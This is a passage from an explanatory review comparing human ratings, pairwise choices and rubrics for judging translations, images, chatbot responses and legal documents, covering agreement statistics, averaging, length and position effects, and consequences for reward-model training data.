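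Some of the noise comes from inconsistent error marking. When two translations contained the same error, translators who saw one translation at a time marked it the same way in both only 27% of the time for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. Translators who saw the two side by side did so 68% and 79% of the time. A judge who penalises an error in one translation and overlooks it in the other records a difference in quality that doesn't exist. This helps explain why separate error marking produced ties in only about 7% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% for choices.

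Seeing two translations also changed which errors people noticed. As the evaluability hypothesis predicts, translators marked more major accuracy errors in the Chinese-to-English texts when they saw two translations side by side. A check of 50 passages found many such errors that they had missed when working on one translation at a time.

Agreement between translators was low throughout. Song and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For English to German, alpha was 0.23 for separate error marking, 0.36 for side-by-side error marking and 0.24 for choices. For Chinese to English, the figures were 0.22, 0.25 and 0.24. Compared with separate error marking, side-by-side marking seems to have raised agreement only modestly, and choices hardly at all. However, choices cost about a third less than error marking.

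The methods agreed far better on whole systems. Song and colleagues picked ten pairs of systems with similar quality. Choices and separate error marking ranked the same system higher in nine pairs, and the choices showed no significant difference in the tenth.

### Images and video

People can judge images faster than translations, so researchers can collect enough choices to compare scales directly. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) describes earlier comparisons between average ratings and scales built from choices. One study of compressed video found a nearly linear relation between the two, and another study found a strong linear relation. For images, ratings and choices can therefore agree on the distances between items as well as their order.

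The agreement may not extend to small differences. Men, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*, point out that collections of distorted images usually contain no more than six levels of each distortion, about as many as a 5-point rating scale can separate. A close match across such widely spaced levels is weak evidence of agreement on images that fall between them. A rater who has already given a 5 also can't score a better image higher later, but could still pick it in a comparison.

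Ratings can also shift between sessions. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* describes an experiment in which people rated blurred, noisy and compressed images in separate sessions. The resulting quality scales differed, and the researchers needed a complicated procedure to combine them.

Forced choice is hard to use with a large collection. Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues (2026), in *DISRQAD*, wanted quality scores for 14,000 images that software had enlarged from small originals. Choices between versions of the same photograph don't put different photographs on a common scale, just as choices between responses to the same prompt don't put responses to different prompts on one. Comparing every pair also takes many judgments, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of versions. Kukuzei and colleagues therefore chose ratings,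 after a trial in which people judged 50 images by both methods.

In the trial, ratings of an image on its own matched the choices better than ratings given with the original photograph in view. This makes sense because the people choosing were asked which version was better, and a version can look attractive without being faithful to the original. The trial is weak evidence about distances because Kukuzei and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each photograph, with three adjustable parameters and only five points. They say the trial doesn't show that the methods are equivalent in general.

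*To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2021) compared the methods on videos of an animated character that gestures while speaking. A hundred people judged how human-like the movements were, both by rating each video from 1 to 5 and by choosing between two videos of the same sentence. The two methods' rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.44, or 0.46 when ties counted. A correlation of 0.44 means that about 72% of all pairs of items were in the same order in both rankings.

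That is lower than the results for sentences, but both methods were fairly noisy. The reliability of an average over 12 people was 0.62 for ratings and 0.77 for choices. Even if both methods measured the same quality, independent noise of that size would limit the Pearson correlation between them to about 0.69 (the square root of 0.62 × 0.77), which is equivalent to a Kendall correlation of about 0.49 for normally distributed scores. The two methods therefore agreed almost as much as they could with this much noise. This estimate is rough, partly because the same people used both methods and may have remembered some of their answers.

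People took 25 seconds per page for choices and 31 for ratings. The software may explain part of the gap, because it let people play both videos at once only when choosing. About 56% preferred choosing, which is too close to half to show a real preference. Wolfert and colleagues also cite a study in which people judged men's strength from photographs. Ratings and choices gave closely correlated scores in that study, but people finished the choices 67% faster.

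### Dialogue systems and language models

In *best–worst scaling*, people see a small set of items, often four, and pick the best and the worst. If someone picks A as the best of four and D as the worst, those two answers give the order of every pair except B and C, which is five of the six possible pairs. In the simplest scoring method, an item gains a point each time somebody picks it as the best and loses one each time somebody picks it as the worst. Wolfert and colleagues cite a study of first impressions of faces in which best–worst scaling gave more repeatable results than ratings.

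Best–worst scaling did not help in an experiment with chatbots. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, asked people to judge replies from three systems in 50 online conversations. Each of four methods had 40 judges. Their version of best–worst scaling was a full ranking from best to worst.

| Method | Agreement on coherence | Correlation between readability and coherence | Average time |
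|---|---|---|---|
| 6-point rating | 0.77 | 0.10 | 33 minutes |
| Magnitude estimation, human reply set at 100 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 43 minutes |
| Magnitude estimation, human reply scored by a formula | 0.81 | 0.77 | 43 minutes |
| Ranking from best to worst | 0.80 | 0.50 | 33 minutes |

Magnitude estimation with a fixed reference gave the highest agreement, although it was among the least repeatable methods for sentences. This result may be misleading, because people who gave magnitude estimates scored readability and coherence almost alike, while people who rated on a 6-point scale treated them as nearly separate qualities (third column). Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that the number attached to the human reply pulled both answers towards it. If so, people agreed partly because they had all started from the same number, and their agreement is weaker evidence of how well they judged the replies.

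In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared methods for ranking four language models: GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Luminous Base. Each model answered a question about a short workplace text many times, and people judged one good and one poor answer from each model. Each method had only five judges. Popp and colleagues used the results to estimate how many people a full study would need and what it would cost at €12 an hour.

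| Method | Average time per person | People needed to compare the four models | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-point rating | 26 minutes | 32 | €169 |
| Yes-or-no agreement with a statement about quality | 33 minutes | 382 | €2,492 |
| Best–worst scaling | 38 minutes | 285 | €2,179 |
| Choice between two | 61 minutes | 299 | €3,673 |

The times are more trustworthy than the costs, because the estimated number of people depends on how large the differences between the models looked to each group of five, and a different five could easily have changed it. Choices took a long time because eight answers made 28 pairs and people judged every pair on ten qualities. Three of the five said the task was tedious, and some began to skim. A single choice can be quicker than rating two items, as it was for gestures, but a complete set of choices takes much longer than a complete set of ratings.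 Researchers can save much of that time by comparing only some of the pairs, as Langsford and colleagues did with random pairs of sentences.

GPT-4 came first overall under all four methods. Llama 2 came second in the ratings and Luminous Base came second in the choices, but each method had five judges, so the difference in second place could easily be due to chance.

### What averaging does to agreement

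Methods agree much better on averages than on single judgements, because random errors cancel. If r is the reliability of one judge, psychologists estimate the reliability of the average of n judges with the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the average = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In the gesture experiment, the reliability of a single judge was 0.14 for ratings and 0.23 for choices. For 12 judges, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.66 and 0.78, close to the 0.62 and 0.77 that Wolfert and colleagues found. Averaging over more judges shrinks the relative advantage of choices. With 100 judges, the formula gives 0.94 for ratings and 0.97 for choices.

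Few studies need that many judgements per item. Langsford and colleagues found that collecting more than about 13 judgements per sentence made scores little more repeatable. In the image trial, averages of 13 ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with averages of 20, though the correlation would probably be lower with entirely new judges.

Averaging over items has the same effect, which explains how translators' judgements could agree on only 55% of individual translations but on nine of ten pairs of systems. Suppose each method favours system A over system B on 60% of passages, and the methods' results are independent. They will agree on 52% of single passages, as in the opening example of two painkiller answers. Over 200 passages, they will agree on the winner more than 99% of the time, because A will almost certainly win the majority under both.

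The high agreement between averages therefore gives little information about single items. It can also hide differences that matter to users. GPT-4 had the best average over its two answers in Popp and colleagues' comparison, but it never wrote the highest-rated answer. It came first because its poorer answer was much better than the other models' poorer answers. Someone choosing a model for unsupervised use would want to know this, and someone who plans to generate many answers and keep the best might do better with a different model.

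Adding judges doesn't remove an error that most of them share. If seeing two sentences together makes people think of green leaves, or a reference value pulls everybody's numbers towards it, a larger sample only makes the wrong result look more certain. If people weigh accuracy more heavily when choosing than when rating, adding judges reduces the noise in each method's average result but not the gap between the two methods, so with enough judges even a small gap becomes statistically significant.

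A reward model pools single choices across similar pairs, so annotators' random mistakes partly cancel. But mistakes they consistently make when comparing two responses side by side become part of what the model learns to reward.

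## Language-model responses judged both ways

Bansal and colleagues were the first to directly compare ratings with choices on chatbot responses, in the experiment behind the orange-peeling example. They used 500 pairs of Alpaca-7B responses, each pair answering the same prompt, and recruited 26 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Thirteen people rated the 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7. The other 13 saw the pairs and picked the better response or "equal". Both groups had the same instructions to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and to use their own judgement. Because the two groups were different people, a difference in their tastes would look like a difference between the methods. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* incorrectly cites the experiment as one in which the same annotators used both methods.

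### Results for 500 pairs

Four people judged every item, and Bansal and colleagues decided each result from three of those judgments, picked at random. For ratings, the response with the higher average won, and for choices, the majority decided. The table shows the share of the 500 pairs with each combination of results.

| | Choosers: tie | Choosers: response 1 | Choosers: response 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
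| Raters: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
| Raters: response 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
| Raters: response 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| Total | 30.9% | 32.0% | 37.1% | |

Raters and choosers agreed on 40.6% of pairs (13.3 + 13.1 + 14.2) and disagreed on 59.4%. The paper's introduction gives 58% disagreement for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which judged a larger set of pairs, but the paper's tables reverse the two figures.

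Bansal and colleagues don't correct for chance agreement, but the totals in their table make it possible. If the two groups' results were independent, both would call a tie in 12.6% of pairs (0.408 × 0.309), both would pick response 1 in 9.3%, and both would pick response 2 in 11.1%, for a total of 33% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (40.6 − 33.0) / (100 − 33.0), or about 0.11, so the two methods agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

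### Most of the disagreement involves a tie

Ties account for about three quarters of the disagreement between the raters and choosers, based on a further calculation from the table. In 45% of pairs, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. The two groups picked opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. When both groups picked a winner, they picked the same one 66% of the time.

The headline number therefore depends heavily on what a tie is worth. Applying three common rules to the same 500 pairs gives these results:

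| Treatment of a tie against a winner | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Full disagreement | 41% | 33% |
| Half an agreement | 63% | 56% |
| Pair left out if either group called a tie | 66% | 50% |

The 63% agreement is little better than the 41%, because each is only 7 or 8 percentage points above chance. The relation between the methods is clearer without the ties, but leaving them out discards almost three fifths of the pairs.

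The two groups mostly called ties on different pairs. Choosers called a tie in 33% of the pairs whose average ratings were equal and in 30% of the pairs where one response was rated higher, so equal ratings barely predicted whether people who saw both responses would find them equal. Ties would matter less if both groups had called them on the same pairs, those in which the responses were about equally good.

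One reason is that choosers had to click a button marked "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)" to declare a tie, whereas ratings produced one automatically whenever two responses had the same average. About 80% of the ratings were above 4, and many were a perfect 7, so many responses shared the top few scores. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between annotators, they rounded the average of three ratings to a whole number, and the high share of ties suggests they did the same here. With rounding, a response rated 5, 5 and 4 ties with one rated 5, 5 and 6, although the second has the higher average.

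Average ratings can also be equal when people disagree, because one rater's strong dislike can cancel out a milder preference shared by two others. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) report that people often preferred different answers to open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time", even though the answers got similar average ratings.

Agreement within a single method also depends on how ties are counted. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts rank three reports at a time, with ties allowed. The reports were long ones that AI systems had compiled from scientific papers. Two experts judging the same pair of reports agreed 55.0% of the time if a tie from one and a winner from the other counted as disagreement. Hwang and colleagues write that giving half credit for those cases raises the figure to 82.9%. But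 half credit could add at most half of the remaining 45 points, for a total of 77.5%, so 82.9% makes sense only if they gave full credit.

In that case the two experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs, slightly more than the 14% between raters and choosers in Bansal and colleagues' data. The comparison is rough because each expert judged alone and the reports were far longer than Alpaca's responses. Still, opposite winners in 14% of pairs is not unusual even when everyone uses the same method.

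### Presentation, format or noise

Bansal and colleagues also asked people to rate the two responses in each pair side by side, each from 1 to 7. These ratings produced a different winner from separate ratings in 58% of the 500 pairs. The two methods used the same scale and differed only in presentation, yet they disagreed almost as often as separate ratings and choices did (59.4%).

Seeing the two responses together appears to explain the whole effect, and picking one instead of giving numbers appears to add nothing. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when they can see a second response, much as they did in Hsee's experiments. The result supports that explanation only if a second round of separate ratings would mostly match the first, and Bansal and colleagues did not repeat any of the three tasks to check. If two rounds of separate ratings also differed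 on 58% of pairs, there would be no sign that presentation had any effect.

Such a high figure is plausible. On average, one person's rating differed by 1.08 points from the mean of three other people's ratings. In pairs where the raters and choosers picked opposite winners, the two responses' ratings were only 1.28 points apart. Averaging over three people removes some of the noise, but with gaps this small, three new raters would often have produced a tie or the opposite winner.

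The effect of answer format is also unclear. Comparing side-by-side ratings with choices would isolate it, since both present the responses together, but Bansal and colleagues don't report that comparison. Song and colleagues compared the two for translations and found that changing only the format caused as much disagreement as changing only the presentation.

Two other checks in the paper come close to a repeat test. In one, Bansal and colleagues redrew the three annotators for each item four times, and the disagreement between methods had a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points across the draws. They drew from only four annotators per item, so any two draws shared at least two of the three people, which almost guaranteed a stable result.

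The other check compared a fourth chooser with the majority of the first three. They agreed 62.7% of the time, with half credit for ties. Raters and choosers agreed 63.1% of the time under the same rule. Switching methods could still have a real effect despite these similar figures, because the first figure compares one person with a group of three, and one person's judgments are noisier than a group's. Two groups of choosers would probably have agreed more often.

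Noise alone could explain the disagreement about winners, as in the example of the painkiller answers. If both methods measured the same thing and each picked the better response 78% of the time, with independent errors, they would agree on the winner 66% of the time, which is how often the raters and choosers agreed.

For comparison, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people judge pairs of chatbot responses on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and then judge some of the pairs again in a later session. In 75 comparisons where people preferred one response the first time, they preferred it again 68.0% of the time. A switch to "about the same" counted as a change. In Bansal and colleagues' data, when the choosers preferred one response, the raters scored it higher than the other in 40% of pairs, the same in another 40% and lower in 21%.

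People repeating one method were more consistent (68%) than two groups using different methods (40%). Some of that gap must come from asking the same person twice, and some from the many accidental ties in the ratings. The difference in method may explain part of the rest, but measuring its effect would require having the same people repeat both tasks on the same responses.

### The same people using both methods

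In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had each person use both methods. They took 100 prompts, with two responses each, from PRISM, a collection of real conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. About half of the 94 participants read the responses, and the others heard speech software read them aloud. Everyone got the two responses one after the other, rated each on a 1-to-100 slider with the number hidden, and then picked the better response or called a tie.

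Readers' ratings of the two responses differed by an average of 41.7 points when they picked a winner and 3.3 points when they called a tie. Ties in the choices therefore went with near-ties in the ratings, which was hardly true in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The size of the gaps alone doesn't show how often readers picked the response they had rated higher.

The design makes close agreement between ratings and choices likely, because the same person gave both moments apart, with both responses in mind, and could simply have picked the one they had rated higher. A slider with 100 positions also produces few accidental ties. The result is good evidence that one person's ratings and choices can agree within a sitting, but weak evidence that one group's ratings would predict another group's choices.

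The rating gap at which people picked a winner instead of a tie also depended on whether they heard or read the responses. When listeners picked a winner, they had rated the two responses 27.9 points apart on average, compared with 41.7 for readers. The median gaps were 20 points for listeners and 34 for readers. If a developer converted ratings into choices by calling any gap under 20 points a tie, nearly half of the listeners' winners would be lost, but fewer of the readers'.

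Broukhim and colleagues averaged about nine ratings per response from readers and about nine from listeners. The two groups agreed on the better response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, barely more than chance. Two groups can therefore rate the same words on the same scale and still disagree about which response is better at least as much as Bansal and colleagues' two groups did. Because hearing a response is different from reading it, however, this was not a repeat test.

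The averages looked fairly reliable, at 0.74 for readers and 0.81 for listeners. But those figures cover all 200 responses, so they also reflect differences between responses to different prompts. A choice depends on the difference between two responses to the same prompt, which may be much smaller.

Jiang and colleagues have collected data that could supply some of the missing repeats. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of responses, choosing the better one and marking the preference as strong or weak. This produced 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. A researcher could split the raters into two groups and the choosers into two groups. For responses that were both rated and compared, the agreement between the two groups within each method would show how much disagreement to expect when the method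 stays the same.

Jiang and colleagues used the data to test how well reward models and other automated judges predict what people prefer. The predictions were worse for responses of similar quality and for responses that people disagreed about. This was true for both ratings and pairwise comparisons.

### Lawyers and a known order

Comparing two methods with each other can't show which is right when they disagree. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tried to solve this by building differences in quality into the responses. They took 30 legal tasks from a collection by Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers. The tasks included drafting a closing checklist and finding weaknesses in a court motion. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for each task at three levels, prompting it for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" depth, precision, completeness,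 reasoning, judgement and nuance.

The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one document at each level. The lawyer either compared the documents in pairs, with no ties allowed, or scored them one at a time with a *rubric*, a list of criteria worth set numbers of points. The lawyers switched methods from one task to the next and never used both on the same task.

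| | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that favour the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The gap looks very different on the two measures of accuracy, mostly because of pooling. Each task has three pairs of levels, and about 17 lawyers compared each pair. If a single choice is right 67% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. The pooled choices put 91% of these pairs in the intended order, close to that prediction. A correlation of 0.908 is therefore possible even when individual lawyers are quite unreliable. Two lawyers comparing the same two levels on the same task favoured the same level only 55% of the time, though they usually saw different versions of the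 documents.

Pooling improved the rubric scores much less. The average scores put 57% of the pairs in the intended order, barely more than single scores did. Yang and colleagues point out that if a rubric awards points for something other than the intended differences, averaging more lawyers' scores makes the rubric's order more certain but no closer to the intended one. If the two methods' remaining errors were unrelated, pooled choices and pooled rubric scores would agree about 56% of the time on which level was better.

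Choosing between two documents was also much faster than scoring one with a rubric, but comparing every pair loses that advantage as the number of documents grows. At the median speed, comparing every pair of six documents would take about 29 minutes, while scoring all six with a rubric would take about 28.

### Quality or length

In 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, the higher-level document was also the longer one, so a lawyer who always chose the longer document would have matched the intended order almost every time.

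Yang and colleagues therefore reversed the lengths in some of the pairs. They kept the excellent document and had Claude write a new version of the lower-level one, which was now longer than the excellent document by about as many words as it had been shorter before. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the other had 1,400, the new target was 2,600. Twelve of the lawyers returned to make 300 choices between the excellent documents and the lengthened ones. They preferred the excellent document in 43.7% of these pairs, down from 70.3% of the original pairs.

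Yang and colleagues split the original preference into a part that follows length (L) and a remainder (Q), assuming that being longer helps a document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

Subtracting the second line from the first gives L = 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. So length accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage over chance. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 12 lawyers, and its 95% interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

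Favoring longer memos is not necessarily a bias, because a longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one leaves out. Lengthening an "intermediate" memo may therefore have improved it. The calculation assumes that rewriting changed nothing that mattered except length, which is hard to believe for documents that grew by hundreds of words. Still, the calculation undermines the claim that lawyers' choices recover quality much better than rubrics do. With length balanced, the model predicts that the excellent document would win 57% of the time, not far above the rubrics' 54%. The rubric figure comes from the original documents, however, and nobody has repeated the length test with rubrics.

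The other experiments don't suggest that length affects only choices. In Bansal and colleagues' data, chosen and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words, and ratings did not rise with length. Broukhim and colleagues found that longer responses got higher slider ratings. Whether people favour longer responses seems to depend on the material at least as much as on the method.

Another weakness of the intended order as a standard is that it was checked partly through pairwise choices. To test whether the levels differed, Yang and colleagues asked an experienced lawyer to review the approach and had GPT-5.4 compare documents in pairs. GPT-5.4 preferred excellent documents to good ones 69% of the time, and good to intermediate ones 67% of the time. The pairwise check may have favoured differences that show up in a comparison over those that show up in a point score.

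### A rubric total is not an overall rating

The weak rubric results provide little evidence about ratings from 1 to 7, because the two tasks involve different judgments. A person rating a response judges its overall quality, while a lawyer using a rubric checks whether the document contains each listed item and deducts points for faults such as invented facts, and the score is the sum. Suppose two memos both identify the contract clause that a takeover would trigger and state the notice period, but only one works out what the clause means for the client's deal. If the rubric has no item for that analysis, the better memo gets no extra points for it.

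Yang and colleagues found signs of this. On individual criteria, excellent and good documents got the same number of points in 75.7% of comparisons. The excellent document got more points in 13.3% and fewer in 11.1%. Removing the deductions hardly changed the order. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items related to the six qualities in the prompt, but mostly to completeness. Depth and judgement, which the prompt also varied, had much less influence on the total.

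The lawyers applied the rubrics with moderate consistency, with a reliability of 0.442 when several of them scored the same document. Carelessness is therefore not the main reason their total scores were only weakly related to the intended order.

A rubric also fixes how much each quality counts, whereas people making an overall judgement use their own weights. In part of their experiment, Hwang and colleagues had experts score each report on relevance, coverage and citations before ranking the reports overall. One expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, and another's followed citations and relevance, so a single formula for combining the scores could not have matched both.

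Hwang and colleagues also had a language model score how fully each report covered its question. For 60 pairs of reports, the model's scores agreed with the experts' coverage scores 58.3% of the time, but with their overall preferences only 25.0% of the time. An overall rating would let each expert weigh the criteria in their own way and would probably match their choices better than a rubric total does.

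The lawyers' experiment therefore changed three things at once when it moved from rubrics to choices. Lawyers picked a document instead of assigning points, saw two documents instead of one, and applied their own idea of quality instead of a fixed list of criteria. Asking lawyers for a single overall rating of each of the same documents would remove the third difference and make the results comparable with Bansal and colleagues' ratings.

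## Repeat and swap tests: order effects and small differences

Researchers can use a *repeat test*, in which the same person answers the same question again, to measure how often a method produces inconsistent answers. In a *swap test*, they also reverse the order of the items to see whether the answer depends on an item's position.

### How order affects choices and ratings

Fechner noticed in his experiments with lifted weights that the order of lifting affected which weight seemed heavier. Psychologists call this a *time-order error*. When people see the items together, they can show a *position effect*, such as a tendency to pick whatever is on the right. Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* a classic experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, who had people choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody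 mentioned position, and people explained their choices by differences they thought they had seen.

A rating can depend on the items that came before it. In 1958, Sherif, Taub and Hovland had people sort small weights into six categories, then do it again while lifting an extra weight before each one. When the extra weight was about as heavy as the heaviest in the set, the other weights seemed heavier than before. When it was much heavier, they seemed lighter. Psychologists call the first effect *assimilation* and the second *contrast*.

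An item's rating also depends on the other items in the set. Allen Parducci found in the 1960s that people judged the same misdeeds more leniently in a list of mostly serious wrongs than in a list of mostly minor ones. His *range–frequency theory* treats a rating as a compromise between the item's position in the range from worst to best and its rank among all the items.

Suppose a response has a quality of 6, and the other four in the batch have qualities of 2, 3, 4 and 10. It is halfway between the worst and the best (0.5) and ranks three quarters of the way up (0.75). If its rating is based on the average of the two, 0.625, it gets 4.75 on a scale from 1 to 7. If the other four have qualities of 2, 8, 9 and 10, the response is still halfway along the range but only a quarter of the way up the ranking, and its rating falls to 3.25. The order within each batch is correct, but ratings from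 different batches are not comparable. Someone choosing between two responses from the same batch would be much less affected, because the other responses shift both in the same direction.

Order is also easier to balance for forced choices than for ratings. Two responses have only two possible orders, while five responses rated in sequence have 120. Researchers who collect ratings can shuffle the items for each person, but they can't show every sequence.

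### A position term in the choice model

Adding a constant, b, to the Bradley–Terry model gives a simple account of position effects:

P(first response chosen) = σ(r_first − r_second + b)

A positive b favours the first response and a negative b favours the second. With b = 0.3, raters choose the first of two equally good responses 57% of the time. The effect with the stockings was much larger, since odds of four to one between the rightmost and leftmost pairs correspond to a b of about 1.4 in favour of the right.

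The table shows how often people pick the better of two responses when b is 0.3.

| Lead of the better response | Shown first | Shown second | Average of both orders | With no position effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal) | 57.4% | 42.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.2 | 62.2% | 47.5% | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 78.6% | 66.8% | 72.7% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 84.6% | 87.7% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 97.6% | 98.1% | 98.2% |

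Showing each pair in both orders puts each response first once, so most of the position bias cancels. The better response's average win rate is still slightly too low. The logistic curve flattens towards the top, so being shown second lowers that response's win rate more than being shown first raises it. If the true lead is 2, a developer who balances the order but leaves position out of the model would estimate 1.97. Estimating the position bias b along with the scores removes this error, because the lead is then halfway between the log-odds for the two orders, 2.3 and 1.7.

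Position matters most for close pairs. Swapping the order changes the win rate by 15 percentage points when the responses are equally good, but by only 1 point when one leads by 4. Swapping can also change the winner, because most people will pick the worse response when it comes first if the other's lead is smaller than b, the advantage of coming first.

When a dataset has only one choice per pair, each pair is judged in only one order. Random order still helps, because the favoured position then goes to better and worse responses equally often. An ordinary reward model scores each response separately, without its position, so the position effect adds noise to the labels. But if one chatbot's responses always come first, the reward model can learn to reward that chatbot's style.

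A model that reads both responses together can learn the position effect directly. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator of this kind that picked the preferred reply 94.9% of the time when that reply always came first. When the researchers swapped the replies, accuracy fell to 19.2%. In 75.8% of pairs, the evaluator picked whichever reply came first.

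An earlier check missed the problem because it used correlation, which a constant bonus for the first position doesn't affect. Swapping the replies moved the scores in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94, which seemed right for a good evaluator. Suppose each score is d + o, where d is the difference in quality between the first reply and the second, and o is the bonus. Swapping the replies changes the score to −d + o, so across many pairs the two scores have a correlation of −1 however large o is. Their average is o, which reveals the bias.

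### Reading a swap test

The share of people who keep their choice after a swap is a poor measure of position bias. With a lead of 2, a person making two independent choices would pick the same response 79.0% of the time with no bias and 78.3% of the time with a bias of b = 0.3. Even with that bias, most changed answers come from ordinary noise.

The direction of the changes is more useful. Let F be the share of pairs in which a judge picks the first position in both orders, and S the share in which the judge picks the second position in both. If the two choices are independent and the better response leads by d, then

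F / S = e^(d + b) × e^(−d + b) = e^(2b)

The lead cancels out, so researchers can estimate b as half the natural logarithm of F / S without knowing how good the responses are. With b = 0.3, picking the first position both times should be about 1.8 times as common as picking the second both times, whether the responses are close or far apart in quality.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports that a group of AI judges, language models that evaluate other models' responses, chose the first position in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second in 4.2%. The formula gives a b of about 0.64, which would split equal responses 65 to 35 in favor of the first. This estimate is rough because the judges differed widely and an AI judge's two answers may not be independent. The bias was strongest when they judged relevance and weakest when they judged naturalness.

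### Position effects in human annotators

There are few measurements of position effects in people who judge chatbot responses, partly because human judgments are expensive to collect. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, a 2023 comparison of people and AI judges, had people judge 15 random pairs of responses for each instruction, in both orders, because judging all 5,250 pairs was impractical.

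*PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of language models in several languages, provides the most direct evidence. It repeated a random 10% of the pairs with the options flipped, and people gave consistent answers more than 90% of the time on average. Ignoring ties, a person who answers consistently picks each position once across the two showings, so only changed answers can move the first position's share of choices away from 50%. If fewer than 10% of answers changed, that share must lie between 45% and 55%, even if every change favoured the same position. The annotators also picked the two options about equally often overall.

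*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a small tilt towards the second response in a dataset collected for Nvidia. Annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, with no clear preference in the rest. The tilt was larger among slight preferences (56% for Response 2) than among stronger ones (52%), as one would expect if annotators let position decide close comparisons.

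But Response 2 may have been better more often. The annotators had also rated each response for helpfulness, and they rated Response 2 higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 higher in 33.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators favoured what they read last. We can't tell which from the ratings, because annotators saw both responses when they rated them, so the order could have affected the ratings as well as the preferences. Showing some of the pairs in reverse order would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

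Both results suggest that position effects in people are small, at least on average. They are much smaller than in some AI judges. In *PRIMEAPE*, the small model Qwen2.5-7B had a position score of +0.48, against an average of +0.14. But neither human study reports the size of the effect for pairs of nearly equal quality, where it matters most.

### How often people repeat a choice

A person may change their mind even if the responses stay in the same order. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and the repeat rate was 68.0%. One response in each pair used details about the person, such as their job and recent events, and the other did not.

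| Original answer | Same response preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The figures show more consistency than they seem to, because random answers would have matched only about 41% of the time, not 50%. Switches to a tie counted as changes, and about 18% of all judgements in the study were ties. If ties are ignored, 68% is the match rate to expect from people who pick their favourite 80% of the time on each occasion (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

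Strong preferences should be easier to repeat, since noise is less likely to reverse them. They were repeated more often here, but a gap of 15 percentage points with so few comparisons could easily be chance (p is about 0.17). That calculation treats the 75 comparisons as independent, although they came from only ten people. The pairs were also unusual because, for each person, an AI model had picked the 15 with the largest differences from 100 candidates. Choices between more similar responses would probably be less repeatable.

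The researchers responded by training and testing their reward model only on the "much better" answers, which left 291 pairs. This gives cleaner labels but removes the close comparisons. A chatbot in training often has to choose between two decent responses, and a reward model trained only on clear winners has less information for comparing them.

Wu used a different method to test how firmly people hold their choices. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot responses and then explained some of their choices. In four of the 20 trials, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. They noticed only 9% of these switches, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none.

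One person judged two answers about why Lucifer is known as the morning star and picked one about the planet Venus. After the switch, the same person praised the other answer for its "specific and accurate information", although it said that Lucifer is a planet.

This experiment is limited evidence against choice data, because the switch happened after people had chosen and so didn't affect the original label. People may also trust a website's record of what they clicked more than their own memory, particularly when the page shows only one response. Some explanations still drew on the response the person had actually picked. The experiment does undermine the use of written explanations to check labels, because people can give a plausible reason for a choice they never made.

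Wu also tested the effect of wrong labels. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal that reward models learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Ordinary noise is milder because it reverses only some of the close labels, but the result is a reason to worry about biases that are strongest in close pairs.

### How often people repeat a rating

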